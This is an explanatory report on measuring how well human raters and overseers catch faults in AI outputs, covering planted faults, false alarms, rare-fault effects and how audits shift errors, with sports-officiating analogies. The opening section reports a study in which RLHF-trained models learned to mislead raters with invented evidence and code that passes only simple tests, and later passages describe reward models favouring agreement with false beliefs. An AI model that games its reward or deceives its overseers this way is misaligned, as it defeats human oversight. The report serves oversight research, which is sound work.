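A rater's error rate also depends on the model that wrote the answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people misjudged the answers a model gave before and after RLHF. For question answering, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see the model's choice and argument. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write tests for it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

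The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and the other with a reward model based on judgments of similar arguments.

| | Change in approval after RLHF | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
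| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models became barely more accurate, even though people approved their answers more often. With the specific reward model, people's error rate was above the 50% expected from guessing. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In programming, the reward counted a program as correct if it passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people wrote only two or three simple tests. The model then produced more programs that passed such tests but were wrong.

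The models were small and dated from 2023, and the time limits were strict, so the exact figures don't apply to current systems. The experiment still shows that known-answer items go out of date. Raters who catch 90% of the faults in last year's answers may catch far fewer in the answers of a new model trained on their choices. An auditor should therefore make new items from the current model's answers and keep a few old ones to tell whether the raters or the answers have changed.

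### How error reaches the reward model

Suppose a well-informed group would choose answer A over answer B 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula represents this as a score difference of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. How rater error affects this difference depends on the kind of error.

If raters click the wrong answer at random 10% of the time, A wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of comparisons. The score difference shrinks to 0.66, but A still ranks first. Random flips cannot reverse the order if they affect fewer than half of the choices. But they make labels less informative, so showing that A is better takes about 74 comparisons instead of 47.

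Suppose raters make no random mistakes, but B is longer and they all favor it by one unit of log-odds (one logit) for its length. The score difference becomes 0.85 − 1 = −0.15, so A wins only 46% of the time and the reward model scores the worse answer higher. With the penalty strength of 0.1 from the earlier example, ideal training would cut the odds of A relative to B to about a fifth of their original value, when it should have raised them.

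A bias of one logit is larger than the average effects in the datasets. If two answers are otherwise equally good, a 59% preference for the more agreeable one corresponds to a bias of about 0.36 logits.

| True preference for the better answer | With 10% random flips | With a bias of 0.36 logits against it | With a bias of one logit against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54% | 46% | 31% |
| 70% | 66% | 62% | 46% |
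| 90% | 82% | 86% | 77% |

The smaller bias reverses only close comparisons, while a one-logit bias reverses any pair in which fewer than 73% would otherwise have preferred the better answer. The effect also depends on how many raters share the bias. If raters with the one-logit bias made only a fifth of the choices in the 70% example, A would still win 65% of the time. The order would reverse only if they made more than about 84% of the choices. A developer should therefore worry more about a bias that nearly everyone shares than about a few extreme raters.

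A small bias in preference data can still do harm, because a reward model that has learned to favour longer responses will also favour them on prompts that no rater saw. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises research in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight length skew in the preference data.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens with agreement. For a prompt that expresses a false belief, they pair each answer that endorses the belief with each answer that corrects it. They convert the share of raters who prefer the endorsement in each pair into log-odds, then average the results. If that average is positive and the Bradley–Terry formula fits the choices, the reward model scores endorsements higher on average. Light training then makes the model endorse the false belief more often. With heavier training, a few endorsements with very high scores can have the same effect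 even if the average is negative.

They also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On about 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers drew several answers from a language model and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

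These scores don't prove that the raters behind the reward models were biased. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when most users' claims are valid, raters can favor agreement for good reasons and the model can still learn that agreement itself is good. Suppose 80 of 100 users hold true beliefs and raters always choose the accurate answer. The raters will then choose agreement 80% of the time. A reward model that can't distinguish true beliefs from false ones would score agreement 1.4 points higher, even for the 20 users who are wrong. Retraining the raters wouldn't help here, because the dataset needs more examples of mistaken users.

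### Do checkable items represent the rest?

The main objection to this design is that it can only test raters on items whose answers somebody can establish, while developers rely on raters most for items where nobody can. If half of a rater's items can be checked, and the rater errs on 4% of those and 20% of the items that can't be checked, the audit will give an error rate of 4% when the true rate is 12%.

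There is good reason to expect such a gap. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, and baseball umpires were biased against repeating their previous call, mostly on borderline pitches. People probably rely more on length or tone when they can't judge the substance. In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that answers to longer clinical cases failed on accuracy and harmlessness much more often than answers to shorter ones. For both short and long cases, the answers that won pairwise comparisons tended to score worse on safety-critical criteria, and they were also longer.

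Matched pairs are the best reply to the objection because they don't need an answer key. Even if nobody knows which of two business strategies is wiser, a rater's preference shouldn't change because one of them has gained two paragraphs of repetition. An auditor can therefore measure length bias on ordinary, uncheckable work by varying the padding. This gives the size of the bias but not the total error rate, since a rater could ignore length completely and still have poor judgment.

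An auditor can also make a checkable item hard for the rater to check. Sharma and colleagues withheld the internet from raters, and Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes for questions whose answers came from people with unlimited time. By varying the time and tools that different raters get for the same item, an auditor could measure how errors increase as checking becomes harder. If the error rate rises from 4% with full access to 18% with almost none, the 18% is the better guide to work that can't be checked. Applying it to such work is still an extrapolation, because a difficult strategic decision may differ from a factual question in other ways besides being harder to check.

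For some ordinary items, the correct answer can be found, but finding it is expensive. A developer could send a random sample of these items to specialists, give them several days for each, and compare their verdicts with the raters'. Where the specialists disagree for reasons the guidelines allow, there is no error rate to estimate, so the auditor can report only how consistent the raters are and how strongly irrelevant features affect their judgments.

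## How often do human overseers catch known faults in AI work?

Known-answer items suit raters, who judge many short answers, but an overseer usually reviews something longer, such as a code change or a research report. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act rely on human overseers, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having an overseer present doesn't make oversight reliable. It describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one step after another stop paying close attention. An approval therefore doesn't show that the overseer would have noticed a fault. An auditor can test this by planting faults and counting how many the overseer catches.

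### Planting a fault

1. Choose pieces of work that someone has already checked thoroughly.
2. Put one defect into some of them. Record where it is, what kind it is and how much harm it would do.
3. Confirm that the defect is real and that the overseer has the information needed to find it. For code, a hidden test should pass on the original and fail on the altered version.
4. Mix altered and untouched pieces into ordinary work, and assign them to overseers at random.
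5. Record each decision, the reason for it and the time it took. A rejection counts as a catch only if the overseer points to the planted defect, because someone who rejects one piece in ten at random will reject some faulty ones by luck.
6. Remove the defect before anyone uses the work.

The untouched pieces are essential, since an overseer who rejects everything would catch every fault.

### Can confidence or activity replace the test?

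It would be easier to ask overseers how sure they are, or to check the software logs to see how much they did, than to measure how many faults they catch. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared both measures with actual results. In the study, 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, and in two it visibly failed them. Participants had to pass these checks before handing in the code, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

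Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't.

How much participants checked was also a poor guide to whether they caught the faults. They did more than the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. The table shows how far they got.

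| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Added only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not one that would expose the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent's code for calculating a customer's balance ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. One participant said of two sets of tests that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some also treated passing tests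 at work as a guarantee that the code was right.

Time spent on a task looks more promising as a sign of careful review. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. But repairing a defect takes time, so the extra minutes may have gone to repairs rather than to more careful review.

An overseer's confidence can rise while the catch rate stays the same. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that answers questions by using a web browser. In the first, people reviewed a long record of the agent's steps. One question was how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six people reviewing those runs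 noticed.

In the second study, which tried shorter summaries, people caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect differences in task difficulty. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

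For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new display. Each participant judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and two in each set were wrong. The agent had made these mistakes itself, and the researchers knew the right answers from a benchmark. The published averages imply the counts in this table.

| | Old display | New display |
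|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught no more wrong answers with the new display. Their accuracy rose slightly because they raised two fewer false alarms, though the study was too small to rule out a real improvement. They also found errors faster (in 230 seconds instead of 271) and became more confident, most of all when they were wrong. A company that judged the display by its users' confidence would have considered it a clear success.

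### Catches and false alarms among education experts

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured false alarms as well as catches in *EduPanel*. Their AI system scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each score. The researchers had replaced some of the scores with false ones at least two points away from the AI's own. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors. An agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as a catch.

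| AI scores shown to the experts | Share that experts disputed |
|---|---|
| **All 26 planted errors** | **44%** |
| Too generous (9) | 51% |
| Too harsh (17) | 40% |
| Two points from the AI's own score | 29% |
| Three points | 41% |
| Four points | 55% |
| **Sound scores (80)** | **10%** |

On the ability scale introduced earlier, catching 44% with 10% false alarms gives a d′ of about 1.1. The design probably helped the experts, because people who have already formed their own view are less likely to accept the AI's. However, teaching quality is partly subjective, and the experts agreed only moderately with one another. A single researcher also set the reference scores after seeing the AI's comments. Some of the apparent misses and false alarms may therefore be legitimate disagreement.

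Catch rates are also low when people review human work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises older trials of scientific peer review. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a paper, and in another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine.

### When one output in a hundred is faulty

The experts' 44% and 10% would have very different consequences depending on how common faults are. The table applies both rates to 10,000 outputs.

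| Share of outputs that are faulty | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,200 | 2,800 | 500 | 81% |
| 10% | 440 | 560 | 900 | 33% |
| 1% | 44 | 56 | 990 | 4% |

If p is the share of outputs that are faulty, H the catch rate and F the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

In the bottom row, the overseer raises 1,034 alarms, of which only 44 are real. Anyone who follows up the alarms will find nothing wrong about 23 times out of 24, and may start to ignore them. The overseer also misses 56% of the faults, so the review lowers the share of approved work that is faulty only from 1% to 0.6%. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of oversight when faults are rare, because this overseer is right about 89.5% of the outputs, while someone who approved everything without looking would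 be right about 99%.

Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would make 31% of the alarms real, whereas catching every fault with the false alarm rate still at 10% would make only 9% of them real. But fewer false alarms would not reduce the 56 missed faults, so an auditor has to report both the false alarm rate and the share of faults caught.

### Why people miss more faults when faults are rare

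The calculation assumes that the experts would do equally well whether faults were common or rare. Faults were common in their study, where the researchers had altered 34 of the 120 scores. Research on visual search suggests that people would catch a smaller share of the faults if only one score in a hundred were wrong.

In the prevalence effect, people find a smaller share of targets and raise fewer false alarms as targets become rarer, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They need more evidence to raise an alarm, but they also look at fewer objects and decide more quickly that nothing is there. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in one artificial baggage task, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

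If the rarity of faults reduced the education experts' catch rate to 30% and their false alarm rate to 4%, 7% of their alarms would be real at a fault rate of 1%, slightly better than before. But they would miss 70% of the faults instead of 56%.

The effect also occurs among specialists at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cases of breast cancer and 50 normal cases to a hospital's routine screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare in the radiologists' daily work. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers than when they read the same images in a session where cancers were common. Routine work also differs from a study session in other ways.

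Airports have planted faults for years to counter this problem. Their threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. It records whether the screener reports the item, then gives feedback. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that at many airports, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

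Adding targets seems to raise detection. In a study described in Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, airport screeners found more banned objects during a set of images where these were common, and kept some of the improvement when the objects became rare again. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier test of seven ways to improve detection of rare targets, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

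The same mechanism can distort an audit, because planting faults makes faults more common. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested this with 290 people who labelled images of blood cells as cancerous or not. They received feedback on a third of the images, which had known answers. Among the rest, the cancerous share stayed at 20%. When the researchers raised the cancerous share of the feedback images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the rest but raised more false alarms. This change raised the cancerous share of all the images only from 20% to 30%.

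Adding reviewers may not help. In a laboratory experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, people missed 51% of cancerous cells when only 10% of the cells were cancerous. A majority vote of seven people missed slightly more, because voting increases errors on cases that most people get wrong.

An auditor who wants to know how overseers perform in ordinary work should therefore plant faults sparingly, as Evans and colleagues did. This is slow, because with one planted fault per 100 pieces, testing 100 faults takes 10,000 reviews. Even then, a catch rate of 44% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. An auditor who can't wait that long can plant faults more densely, but should report how common they were and treat the catch rate as optimistic.

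### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Airport screeners caught 88% of the projected threats at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. But when 51 screeners examined a sample of the images, they judged 34% to be unrealistic. Some items seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others were in places where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. Unrealistic threats are probably easier to spot, so the hit rate likely overstates how many real threats screeners would find. The hit rate can still help to compare screeners, because those who do better on projected threats also tend to do better on a separate certification test.

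The way researchers select planted faults can also make them too easy to catch. Dong and colleagues excluded errors that an expert could recognise only by using knowledge from outside the video. This made the test fair, but it removed a kind of error that experts miss in practice. One video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI flagged the mistake.

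A benchmark for AI reviewers shows how much the type of fault matters. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models had found nearly every error in an earlier, more basic set, so Litvak made these subtler, partly by deleting information instead of inserting mistakes. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. For example, no system flagged that one paper lacked a statement, which Litvak had removed, that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions.

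Human overseers may have the same weakness, since a reader has to think of a missing sentence to notice its absence. The benchmark tested only AI systems, so it can't confirm this. It also didn't measure false alarms, and Litvak doesn't know how closely the planted errors match those in real papers.

The mix of faults in an audit can greatly change the measured catch rate. For example, an overseer who catches 90% of inserted mistakes and 30% of omissions would have a catch rate of 60% in an audit with equal numbers of each. If 80% of the faults in real work are omissions, the overseer's true catch rate is 42%.

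Records of past faults can help to set the mix, but they leave out faults that nobody found. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that, among bugs that arose naturally in software projects, the best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of those people had found before accepting the code, but only 64.2% of those found afterwards. Bugs that one reviewer misses are apparently harder for the next one too, and bugs that nobody has found may be harder still. An auditor should therefore copy faults that reached users as well as faults that reviewers caught.

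Catch rates are also hard to measure by counting natural errors as they happen. In three X-ray experiments run by people and AI agents together, the human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents, according to *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026). These aren't ordinary catch rates, because other agents often corrected an error before the human had to. The total also can't include errors that everyone missed.

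### What should the audit report?

A single catch rate can hide the faults that matter most. This invented audit covers 120 planted faults.

| Planted fault | Number | Reported by overseers | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation, minor harm | 40 | 30 | 28 |
| Wrong calculation, severe harm | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| Missing requirement, minor harm | 40 | 14 | 10 |
| Missing requirement, severe harm | 20 | 6 | 3 |
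| **All** | **120** | **68 (57%)** | **58 (48%)** |

Overseers reported 57% of all faults. Of the missing requirements that would do severe harm, they reported only 30% and corrected 15%. Rates for small groups of faults need a margin of error, because six catches out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 52%. The auditor should plant more faults in the groups where a miss would do the most damage.

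The report should also give the false alarm rate on untouched work, measured after the recheck of rejected pieces described earlier. It should estimate how common faults are in ordinary work, so that readers can calculate what share of alarms will be real.

The time spent on each piece matters alongside the catch rate, because a slower overseer can catch a larger share of faults but fewer in total. An overseer who catches 60% of faults and spends 40 minutes on each piece can review 60 pieces in a 40-hour week. One who catches 50% and spends ten minutes on each can review 240. If a tenth of the pieces are faulty, the slower overseer will catch about four faults a week and the faster one 12. The slower one may still be the better choice for work where a single miss could be disastrous. Times for sound and faulty pieces should be reported separately, because repairs add to the time spent on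 faulty ones.

Correction should be measured separately from detection, because overseers can notice a fault without fixing it. In four tasks in the programming study, participants recognised a silent defect but failed to fix it. Dong and colleagues found that experts changed their own scores in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error, and in 17% of cases where it was sound. They concluded that experts often recognise a bad score without revising their own. But an expert whose first score was already right had no reason to change it, so these figures don't show how many errors would have survived. It is more reliable to rerun the hidden test after the overseer returns the code, and to check both that the planted defect is gone and that the repair hasn't broken anything else.

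## Does being checked remove mistakes or move them?

An audit with planted faults measures how overseers work during the audit. If they know about it, they may work differently from before. They may take more care, which would reduce both misses and false alarms. But they can also avoid the mistake that gets them into trouble by making more of the other kind, and an audit that counts only the first kind would record this as an improvement.

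### Line calls before and after players could challenge them

Professional tennis is a good place to study the effects of being checked because the Hawk-Eye tracking system was recording where balls landed at some tournaments in 2005, before players could use it to dispute calls. Tournaments began allowing challenges in March 2006. After a challenge, a large stadium screen shows where the ball landed, and officials must reverse the call if it was wrong.

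Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 men's matches without challenges with 589 that allowed them. The Hawk-Eye records don't include the officials' calls, so the researchers inferred them from what happened next. For example, if a ball landed out but the player who hit it won the point, officials must have called it in. Separate challenge records showed which calls officials had reversed, so the researchers could measure the officials' original decisions.

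Overturning an "out" call can cause more trouble for officials than overturning an "in" call. When Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called "in" was out, the challenger normally wins the point. When a ball called "out" was in, the call has already stopped the rally, so the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that ruling too. An official who wants to avoid a second argument therefore has a reason to call doubtful balls in.

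Officials did shift in that direction. On balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls was 8.6 percentage points higher with challenges, from a base of about 25%. On balls up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls was 4.1 points lower. Neither change is statistically significant at the 5% level by itself. The evidence for a shift is the difference between the two sides of the line. The change just outside was 14.5 points greater than the average change in the first 40 mm inside (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 25.9).

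Without challenges, officials got about 14% of calls within 100 mm of the line wrong. With challenges, the rate was 1.1 points lower, a difference that chance could explain. So there is no sign that officials became more careless overall because Hawk-Eye would catch their mistakes. They made fewer mistakes on balls 20 to 100 mm from the line, but their error rate on serves within 20 mm rose by 7.3 points, from about 32%.

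Tournaments did not adopt challenges at random, and nearly all the matches without challenges came earlier, so something else may have changed. A leading tennis official told Almog and colleagues that training, assessment and the pool of umpires had stayed much the same, but the data don't identify individual officials. When the researchers used only tournaments observed both with and without challenges, the 14.5-point contrast fell to 10.2 points and was no longer significant.

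Comparing calls within the same match keeps differences between tournaments from affecting the result. After a call was reversed, officials' later close calls shifted away from the mistake they had just made, and shifted more when that mistake was an "out" call. This fits the idea that they especially wanted to avoid wrongly stopping a rally. The evidence isn't conclusive, because players choose which calls to challenge.

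### When is review worth its cost?

If tennis officials start to make different mistakes once Hawk-Eye is introduced, counting how many of their existing mistakes it would correct will give the wrong estimate of its value. The table shows what happened per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line.

| | Mistaken "in" calls | Mistaken "out" calls |
|---|---|---|
| First calls that were wrong, without challenges | 5.61 | 8.28 |
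| First calls that were wrong, with challenges | 6.19 | 6.27 |
| Mistakes that challenges corrected | 2.09 | 1.35 |
| Mistakes left | 4.10 | 4.92 |

Challenges corrected 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls and 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls. Applying those rates to the original mistakes predicts that 10.2 would remain per 100 calls, but only 9.0 did. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm and corrections cost nothing, it is worth spending about 32% more on the challenge system than that prediction suggests.

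The general calculation allows for unequal harm. For each kind of mistake, let E₀ and E₁ be the shares of calls that are wrong at first without and with review. Let c be the share of those mistakes that review corrects, w the harm from a mistake left standing, and k the cost of putting a corrected one right. Then, adding up both kinds,

saving per call = sum of [E₀w − E₁((1 − c)w + ck)]

Review is worth buying if this saving is larger than the cost of running it. At the top 2007 price of $50,000 per court per week, Hawk-Eye cost $80 per close call, assuming 625 close calls a week. Suppose a mistaken "out" call does $400 of harm, a mistaken "in" call does $4,000, and corrections are free. The simple estimate of the saving is then about $83 per call, so the organiser should buy the system. Allowing for the officials' response lowers the saving to about $74, so the organiser shouldn't buy it,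 even though fewer mistakes remain than the simple estimate predicted. The simple estimate is the higher of the two only when a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call.

The method is more useful than the 32% figure. The table uses raw error rates, and the extra saving comes from a fall in first mistakes that is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the type of ball and match.

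### Umpires under baseball's challenge system

When baseball introduced challenges in 2026, umpires' mistakes shifted too, but the total fell. Lee and colleagues estimated where umpires switched from calling balls to calling strikes at each edge of the zone, which measures their threshold, and how sharply they switched, which measures how well they tell close pitches apart. In 2026 the boundary moved inwards by more than expected from the trend since 2015, on every edge except the top. The sharpness of the switch stayed on its earlier trend.

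The next table covers pitches within three inches of an edge. A changeup is a slower pitch thrown to look like a fastball.

| | 2015–2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Four-seam fastballs** | | |
| Outside the zone, called strikes | 41.9% | 25.0% |
| Inside the zone, called balls | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| All mistakes | 27.1% | 19.9% |
| **Changeups** | | |
| Outside the zone, called strikes | 40.8% | 20.2% |
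| Inside the zone, called balls | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| All mistakes | 26.9% | 19.2% |

Judged by the automated zone of 2026, umpires had been calling far too many strikes, so a stricter threshold removed more mistakes than it added. Moving a threshold can therefore be an improvement if the old one was in the wrong place. But earlier umpires weren't trying to apply the 2026 zone. MLB also introduced that zone and the challenges together, a year after it had tightened its grading of umpires, so the study can't show how much of the change came from challenges.

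Umpires' response to individual corrections is easier to isolate. After a challenge turned a ball into a strike, umpires called a slightly larger zone at that edge for the rest of the game than in games where the challenge failed. Changing a strike to a ball seemed to shrink the zone, but this effect was not statistically significant. Neither effect was detectable by the umpire's next game. Umpires also get little of this feedback, since players make about four challenges a game and, as the Associated Press reported, win 54% of them. According to Almog and colleagues, *Avoiding Being Caught*, a 2026 working paper by Michopoulos and colleagues, also found that uneven pressure from challenges can shift umpires' thresholds within a game.

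Older research on monitoring found similar results. Lee and colleagues cite work by Flannagan and others in which umpires became more precise at distinguishing close pitches over the years, but their biases persisted. They also cite a 2019 study by John Charles Bradbury, who found some evidence that the QuesTec cameras reduced slacking but stressed that umpires already responded to the league's instructions.

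### Does publicity remove a bias?

In May 2007 the *New York Times* put Price and Wolfers' study of racial bias in basketball on its front page, and star players discussed it in the media. In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2014), Pope, Price and Wolfers repeated the original test on the seasons immediately before and after this publicity.

| Seasons starting in | Extra fouls per 48 minutes when the whole crew is of the other race | 95% confidence interval |
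|---|---|---|
| 1991–2002 | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.30 |
| 2003–2006 | 0.23 | 0.05 to 0.41 |
| 2007–2010 | 0.00 | −0.17 to 0.17 |

The researchers conclude that the bias "completely disappeared". The estimate fell from 0.23 to zero, but the drop is significant only at the 10% level, and the interval around the new estimate still includes a bias almost as large as the original one. The study also had no comparison group of referees who hadn't heard the news.

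The NBA, which had denied that the bias existed, doesn't seem to have removed it deliberately. League administrators told the researchers that they had not discussed the study with referees or changed their training or incentives. The NBA had a public position to defend, but the data support its account. The referees who left after 2007 had been no more biased than those who stayed, and mixed-race crews did not become more common after the publicity.

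Pope and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that referees became aware of their bias and changed how they made decisions. Referees may also have reacted to being watched for this bias. The difference matters to an auditor because a confidential report might make people aware of their bias but would not expose them to public scrutiny. The researchers leave open whether telling people privately would work as well.

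Scrutiny doesn't reduce every bias. Parsons and colleagues found racial bias among baseball umpires only where scrutiny was low, but Green and Daniels found a different bias that grew with the television audience, according to an interview on the public radio station WRVO (2014). Umpires become more likely to call a strike when one more ball would force in a run that might win the game. The explanation given in the interview is that umpires fear being blamed for a decisive mistake, and fear it more when more people are watching. Scrutiny may therefore discourage the most embarrassing mistake, whether or not it's the most common or the most harmful.

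### Overcorrection in women's basketball

People who worry about appearing biased might also overcorrect. In *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection*, Colombe, Krumer and colleagues (2025) looked for this in the Women's National Basketball Association (WNBA), which had its own referees. They expected little bias there before 2007 because of the league's long commitment to equality.

They classified players and referees as black or not in two ways, with a face-recognition algorithm and with people who judged photographs. They also measured skin tone from the photographs. In the first two columns below, a positive number means players get more fouls from crews of the other race. The last column shows how fouls change when the difference in skin tone between a player and the crew grows by one standard deviation. All figures are fouls per 40 minutes, the length of a WNBA game.

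| Seasons | Race judged by algorithm | Race judged by people | Skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2006 | +0.08 | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| 2007–2010 | −0.18 | −0.26 (significant) | −0.09 (significant) |
| 2011–2014 | +0.21 | +0.22 | +0.03 |

From 2007 to 2010, referees seem to have called fewer fouls on players who looked less like them. Colombe and colleagues interpret this as overcorrection that later wore off. The skin-tone results fit that interpretation best, since they are close to zero before and after that period.

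The results based on race are much less clear. The algorithm and the people agreed on about 95% of classifications, but people counted 27 of the 69 referees as black and the algorithm counted 23. The main result is statistically significant with only one of the two sets of labels. These results also don't establish that the referees were unbiased to begin with. With the people's labels, the 95% interval for 2004–2006 runs from about −0.23 to 0.44, which includes a bias as large as the one in men's basketball. The estimates for 2011–2014 are also about that size, so an ordinary bias might have been interrupted for a few years and then returned.

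### What should change when the people checked are raters?

The sports studies suggest that raters may shift their thresholds when an audit begins. There is also some evidence from work closer to rating. Epping and colleagues' blood-cell experiment, described earlier, suggests that the mix of known-answer items given with feedback can itself shift a threshold. Almog and colleagues also mention a separate 2026 study by Almog, Lippman and Martin, in which workers changed the quantity and quality of their output when an AI evaluated them. The recommendations below about starting an audit, reporting a bias and following it up are inferences from the sports studies, not findings about raters.

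Measuring both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections before and after an audit begins shows whether the audit removes mistakes or moves them. In this invented example, raters judge equal numbers of faulty and sound answers.

| | Faulty answers approved | Sound answers rejected | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 30% | 16% | 23% |
| During the audit, if raters only become stricter | 16% | 30% | 23% |
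| During the audit, if raters become more careful | 16% | 16% | 16% |

A developer who counted only the faulty answers that raters approved would report the same success whether checking had removed mistakes or turned them into wrongful rejections. That oversight is easy to make because wrongly rejected work seldom comes to light. Raters can work out which kind of mistake gets noticed, much as tennis officials could. Checking rejected answers as often as approved ones, and weighting each kind of mistake by the harm it does, would remove some of the raters' incentive to trade one kind for the other.

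The developer has to collect the "before" figures without announcing the audit, by mixing known-answer items into ordinary work for a few weeks. Detecting a shift as large as the one in tennis, from 25% to about 34%, takes around 435 faulty items in each period. Checking whether the rate of the opposite mistake changes takes a similar number of sound items. Spread across 100 raters, that is only four or five items of each kind per rater in each period.

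Developers can also avoid the main weakness of the tennis and baseball studies by announcing the audit to a randomly chosen half of the raters first and comparing the two halves over the same weeks. Raters talk to one another, so randomising whole teams is safer where there are enough teams. The guidelines should stay the same during the comparison, or the developer will have the same problem as in baseball, where a new standard and a new check arrived together.

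Giving a rater feedback on a known-answer item reveals that the item was a test. A developer can therefore give feedback on one set of these items, for training, and keep a second set hidden, for measurement only. The hidden set should have roughly the same mix of faulty and sound answers as ordinary work, so that it doesn't shift the threshold it measures.

**Raters may learn the test.** They may recognise old items or share the answers. To detect this, the developer can write a large batch of items and randomly choose which to release now and which to hold back. Suppose that after three months raters get 5% of the released items wrong but 12% of the items they haven't seen. Random selection makes the two groups about equally difficult, so the gap is probably there because raters have learned the released items, and 12% is the better guide to ordinary work. A rater might also recognise new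 test items by their style. In that case, rechecking a random sample of the rater's ordinary work would show a higher error rate than the test did.

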